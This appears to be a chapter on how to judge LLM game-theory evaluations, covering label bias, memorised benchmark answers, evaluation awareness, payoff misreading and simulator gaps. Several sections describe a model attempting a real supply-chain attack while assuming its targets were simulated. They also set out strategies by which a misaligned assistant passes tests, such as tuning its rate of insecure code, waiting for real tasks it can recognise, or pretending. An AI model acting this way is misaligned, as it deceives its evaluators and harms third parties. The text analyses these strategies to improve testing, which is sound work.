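In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only mistake a self-interested player can make is to cooperate. An agent that tries to maximise its own payoff but picks the wrong action 30% of the time will therefore seem to cooperate 30% of the time, and this cooperation will disappear as the agent improves. Cecilia Tilli warns in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that people could mistake such incompetence for safe behaviour.

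Language models do make many such mistakes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games with random payoffs against an opponent that chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The models could see the payoffs and the opponent's past moves. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's probabilities from the language model's internal activity, and they call this prediction the language model's internal belief.

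In about 95% of 1,000 games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own internal belief. Llama 3.1 70B's play closed only 34% of the gap between the payoff from random choice and the best possible payoff. Acting on its internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap, so the model had the information it needed but used it poorly.

Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. The models often chose the best response with a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labelled B. Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels and found that the bias followed the letter, not the position in the list. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

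The study did not measure cooperation, and most games with random payoffs are not social dilemmas. Newer models also make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its beliefs in games with two actions, but did so less often in games with three. Coding agents have far more than three options, so mistakes could still explain some of their apparent cooperation.

An analyst can estimate the effect of a label by swapping it. Suppose an agent Waits in 80% of sessions when Wait is called A and in 30% when it is called B. A simple explanation is that it picks A automatically with probability $b$, and otherwise Waits with probability $c$:

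$$b + (1-b)c = 0.8, \qquad (1-b)c = 0.3.$$

This gives $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$. Half of the agent's choices depend only on the letter. In the other half, which depend on the options themselves, it Waits 60% of the time.

Another check is to use a game in which the cooperative action is also the self-interested one, as in GT-HarmBench's No Conflict scenarios. Of the 15 models tested on these, 13 always chose the best outcome, and the other two did so 96% of the time. This suggests that the models understood the stories, but a model that prefers pleasant-sounding actions might also have passed.

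A harder version makes the pleasant-sounding action the wrong one. In the repository example, the analyst could swap two payoffs so that each agent gets 3 if both Wait and 6 if both Force, as might happen if the agents work on separate files and waiting only wastes time. Forcing is now better for each agent whatever the other does, and the total is highest when both Force. A selfish agent and a cooperative one should therefore both Force, so an agent that still Waits isn't responding to the payoffs.

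### Games the model has read about

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and repeat the standard answer. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that a model may also recognise a published benchmark, either because its training data included the questions or because it can infer the source from related material. People write more about more useful benchmarks, which makes models more likely to recognise them.

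It is hard to tell from ordinary results whether a model is remembering an answer or calculating it. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their Prisoner's Dilemmas, models nearly always defected, which is both the textbook answer and the one a self-interested player would calculate.

Changing a single payoff can help show whether an agent is reasoning from the payoffs or repeating a familiar answer. In the repository example, suppose each agent gets 1 instead of 3 when both Force. The table still looks much like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the game is now Chicken. The analyst tells the agent that its partner always Forces. Forcing back earns 1 and Waiting earns 2, so an agent that still Forces may be repeating the answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

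Testing on unfamiliar games is another option. If neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, there are 144 strategically distinct games with two players and two actions each, and 12 of them are symmetric. GT-HarmBench uses the six symmetric games that game theorists have studied most. The other six are much less well known, and few people have written about most of the asymmetric games.

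Keeping test questions private also helps, although they could leak each time the test is run on a developer's servers. Familiarity with the material doesn't always make a result invalid, because the deployed model has read the same textbooks. But a real conflict over merges may not resemble the textbook examples, so the model may not apply what it has read.

### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes how the model behaves, it undermines the result. Two recent measurements of evaluation awareness seem to disagree completely.

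Cobben and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 read 2,666 reasoning traces from ten models playing GT-HarmBench. It flagged nine traces (0.34%), seven of them from Prisoner's Dilemmas, and no model had more than 2% of its traces flagged. By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as people intend.

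These figures can't be compared directly, because they count different things. The judge in the first study looked for traces in which a model recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass. A model that wrote "this may be a test, but I would do the same anyway" would fit AISI's description but not the first study's. The first study also used much older models, and asked them only to choose between two actions in a story. For five of the ten models, the judge saw a summary of the reasoning, which could easily leave out a passing remark. Both methods would miss a suspicion that the model never put into words.

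Neither figure is enough to show how misleading a test is. Let $a$ be the probability that a model suspects a test when it is in one, and $d$ the probability that it suspects one in real use. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it is suspicious, and $m_0$ the rate when it isn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, misbehaviour is more common in real use than in the test by

$$(a - d)(m_0 - m_1).$$

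Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 10% of real sessions, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it isn't suspicious but never when it is. It will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 4.5% of real sessions. If it were as suspicious in real use as in tests, the two rates would be the same. An analyst therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and whether that suspicion changes its behaviour.

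Comparing sessions in which the model suspects a test with sessions in which it doesn't is a poor way to measure how suspicion affects behaviour, because a tempting opportunity may itself make the model suspicious. It is better to add or remove clues that the situation is a test and see whether behaviour changes. In a multi-agent test, the other agents can be clues. For example, a scripted partner that chooses Force on every merge and never answers a message looks artificial, so the analyst should also use partners that talk and vary their work.

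A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated doesn't excuse bad behaviour. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The results were similar for other developers' models.

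Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence of safety, because the model may have been trying to pass. Bad behaviour is much stronger evidence of a problem, because the model could also mistake a real deployment for a simulation and do the same thing there.

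### Treating the test as a game

Kovařík and colleagues analyse testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI system. Their example is a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned assistant wants to write insecure code after deployment. A company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it finds no insecure code. People then use the assistant 10,000 times.

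Suppose the assistant can't tell a test from real use and has no memory of earlier tasks. It can only choose a probability $p$ of writing insecure code on each task. If it gets 1 for every insecure result after deployment and nothing otherwise, its expected payoff is

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p,$$

the chance of passing every test times the number of insecure results if it does. The best choice is $p = 1/1001$. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and produces about ten insecure results if it passes.

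The next table compares this case with three others. The third row shows the case where one real task in a hundred contains something that could never appear in a test, and nothing in any test reveals that it is a test. The assistant then does best by writing insecure code only on those real tasks.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing the tests | Insecure results if deployed | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
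|---|---|---|---|
| writes insecure code 1% of the time, without strategy | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | 0.004% |
| chooses its own rate, can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| recognises 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| always knows which tasks are real | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The same perfect score on 1,000 tests can therefore be overwhelming evidence of safety or no evidence at all, depending on what the assistant can recognise. In the third case, running more tests doesn't help. If a fraction $q$ of real tasks are recognisable and there are $N$ tests, the assistant's best policy is to wait for a recognisable task whenever $q > 1/(N+1)$. With 1,000 tests, it is enough for one real task in a thousand to be recognisable. Adding tests lowers this threshold, so waiting becomes the best policy for more assistants.

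The evaluator may also fail to recognise harm. Kovařík and colleagues add an action called "pretend", which serves a misaligned assistant's goals as well as possible without any risk of detection. Such an assistant never truly complies, because pretending serves its goals better and looks the same to the evaluator. In the repository, Hide would be an example of pretending if the agents could edit the log without ever getting caught.

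These models are deliberately simple, and small changes to their assumptions can reverse the results. In the second case, an assistant that got a payoff of 0.001 from each honest task after deployment would never write insecure code, because the risk of losing 10,000 such tasks would outweigh the gain. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying a result about a model to reality. In the second case, for example, a company could make the harm as small as it likes by running enough tests, but only if the assistant can neither pretend nor recognise any real tasks.

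The analysis applies even to AI systems without conscious plans. In one experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to keep out fast replicators by measuring replication rates in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test could select for the same pattern.

The best remedy is to make tests and real use harder to tell apart. An analyst can draw test tasks from real logs, or the company can limit deployed agents to the kinds of task that the tests covered. Neither is likely to work perfectly, so the company also needs to check a sample of real sessions.

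### Payoffs the model does not pursue

A researcher can write payoffs into a prompt, but the model may misread them or act on other goals. The Prisoner's Dilemma in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* shows how much can depend on how the model reads the numbers. The table gives one player's number for each pair of choices.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player picks A** | 6 | 0 |
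| **Player picks B** | 10 | 2 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whether its numbers are points to gain or penalties to avoid, but defection, the action that is always better for the player, is B in the first case and A in the second. The researchers describe the numbers as payoffs when they introduce the game and as penalties when they report the results, and they count A as defection. They also speculate that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes maximised its penalties in the Vietnamese version. A self-interested agent that made that mistake would choose B, and the researchers would count that as cooperation.

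The same study multiplied every number by 0.1 or by 10. This changes no best response, so a player that only maximised its total would play the same way. GPT-4o became more selfish when the numbers were smaller, and Mistral Large when they were larger. Instructions about personality had a much stronger effect than scaling the numbers. Claude's cooperation under a selfish prompt, mentioned in the second section, was slight. It contributed about 2% of the time, compared with zero for GPT-4o.

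GT-HarmBench also leaves unclear whose payoff the model should pursue. Cobben and colleagues note that the models they tested recommend actions to a person. A model that advises a defence minister to accept limits on weapons might behave differently if it controlled the weapons itself.

An agent may also understand the payoffs but care about the other agent's score as well as its own. Suppose an agent in the repository values its own score plus $\alpha$ times the other agent's. If the other agent Waits, Waiting is worth $6 + 6\alpha$ and Forcing is worth $8 + 2\alpha$, so Waiting is better when $\alpha > 0.5$. If the other agent Forces, Waiting is worth $2 + 8\alpha$ and Forcing is worth $3 + 3\alpha$, so Waiting is better when $\alpha > 0.2$. Two such agents are therefore playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in the analyst's table only if $\alpha$ is below 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.3$ they are playing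 Chicken, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ they always Wait.

To estimate $\alpha$, the analyst can gradually raise $T$, the payoff from Forcing against an agent that Waits. The agent should switch to Forcing when $T$ passes $6 + 4\alpha$, so a switch at 8.4 implies that $\alpha$ is 0.6. If the agent never switches, or switches back and forth, no fixed weight explains its behaviour.

The original payoff table is still useful even if the agents don't pursue its payoffs, because users may choose agents by their scores. A repository full of considerate agents may be stable only until users start comparing scores, so an analyst should solve both versions of the game.

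### What the simulator leaves out

Even if agents understand and pursue the right payoffs, the simulator may lack something that matters in the real setting. If every simulated payoff were within $\eta$ of the real one, then by the same argument as for sampling errors, an equilibrium of the simulated game would have a real regret of at most $2\eta$. But the analyst can't determine $\eta$ from simulation. No general theorem limits how far a simulator can be from reality, just as a failed search for new strategies doesn't prove that none exist.

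Omitting one feature from a simulation can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose the real repository has a human reviewer who rejects many forced changes, which lowers the payoff from Forcing against an agent that Waits from 8 to 5. Waiting is now the best response to Waiting, so Wait/Wait becomes an equilibrium. The simulated payoff is wrong by 3, and the bound allows a regret of up to 6, more than any agent could gain by switching in the original table.

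GT-HarmBench deliberately leaves out a lot, including repeated play, larger groups, unequal players and private information. Cobben and colleagues defend this by arguing that simple games already contain the conflict between individual and group interests, and that failures in them are informative. They expect their findings to carry over to unequal players and larger groups, but not necessarily to repeated games or games with private information. The first expectation is untested and may be too optimistic. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, for example, collusion nearly disappeared when the number of patient sellers rose from three to five.

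An analyst can look for serious omissions by asking the people who run the real system what the simulator lacks, then adding those features one at a time. Features that don't change any best response can stay out. A stronger check is to predict something measurable, such as how often agents Force in a typical week, and compare the prediction with real logs that weren't used to build the simulator.

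### Measuring properties instead of whole dilemmas

Tilli thinks researchers should stop basing evaluations of agents on simulated dilemmas. She gives four reasons. Simple games are too far from real situations, while complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Irrelevant details in a dilemma's description affect the results. Models may cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals. Finally, a dilemma unlike the model's normal work may be easy to recognise as a test.

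Her alternative is to study the properties of agents that make interactions go well or badly. This involves measuring how a property affects outcomes and how far a given agent has it. Piatti and colleagues did the first when they reminded fishing agents to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. Tilli groups the properties into five clusters, which the table illustrates with the repository.

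| Cluster | Example of a property | Measurement in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motivations | willingness to help others at a cost to itself | the weight $\alpha$ on the other agent's score |
| Understanding itself and others | assumptions about unknown partners | whether it Waits on the first merge |
| Communication and commitment | keeping promises when this is costly | whether it respects an agreed division of files |
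| Norms | punishing those who break rules | whether it reports an agent that edits the log |
| Strategic ability | how easily others can exploit it | how much it loses to an agent that always Forces |

A property is easier to test thoroughly than a whole dilemma, because researchers can measure it in many tasks and check whether the results agree. Some of those tasks can look like ordinary work. The approach distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent that can deceive others but rarely does poses a different problem from one that deceives whenever it can. Tilli doesn't classify the properties as good or bad, because that depends on the agent's other properties and where people deploy it.

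The main objection is that interactions can produce results that no single property predicts. For example, two agents that both Reciprocate each look well protected when tested separately against an agent that always Forces. But if they work together and one Forces by mistake on the second merge, the other retaliates on the third, the first retaliates for that on the fourth, and they take turns Forcing for the rest of the session. They average 5.4 and 4.8 instead of 6 each. A second mistake could leave both Forcing on every merge. The harm comes from the combination of prompt retaliation, occasional mistakes and a partner with the same rule.

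Tilli accepts part of this objection. She writes that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, and that identifying such cases is important. She also worries that earlier work may become obsolete if researchers overlook a key property or define it badly, so she allows simulations as tests of hypotheses. Researchers would measure the properties first, predict what a group of such agents will do, and then run the simulation to check the prediction.

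The repository analyst could use the two agents' error rates, and the fact that both retaliate at once, to calculate their expected scores before pairing them. If the real scores were much lower, some other property would have to explain the difference. Magistrali and Shani forecast dismissed alerts in a similar way.

Using both methods this way seems better than choosing between them. Measuring properties doesn't avoid the problems in this section, because the results of a promise-keeping test can also depend on its wording, its language and clues that it is a test. It can't replace an empirical game either, since a list of properties doesn't show whether a user would gain by switching agents. The most capable models are now better at pursuing goals than those available when Tilli wrote. This probably makes her concern about incompetence less serious for them, but it makes her concern about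 models that recognise tests more serious.

### A checklist for a published result

1. Find out which models the researchers tested, and whether anyone still uses them.
2. Decide whether the result is about behaviour, stability or harm. A cooperation rate is evidence only about behaviour.
3. Look for reruns with different wordings, languages, labels and orders. If there are none, the result applies to one prompt.
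4. Check that choices change sensibly when the payoffs change, including in a version where the textbook answer is wrong. Otherwise, don't infer an agent's motives from its choices.
5. Consider whether the agents could have recognised the test. Take bad behaviour seriously either way, and give good behaviour less weight if the test was easy to recognise.
6. For a claimed equilibrium, compare the payoff difference that supports it with the sampling error, and find out how thoroughly anyone searched for a better strategy.
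7. List what the real setting has that the simulator lacks, and work out whether anything on the list could change a best response.
8. Look for a prediction that the researchers checked against data from outside the simulator. If there isn't one, treat the result as a hypothesis about the real setting.
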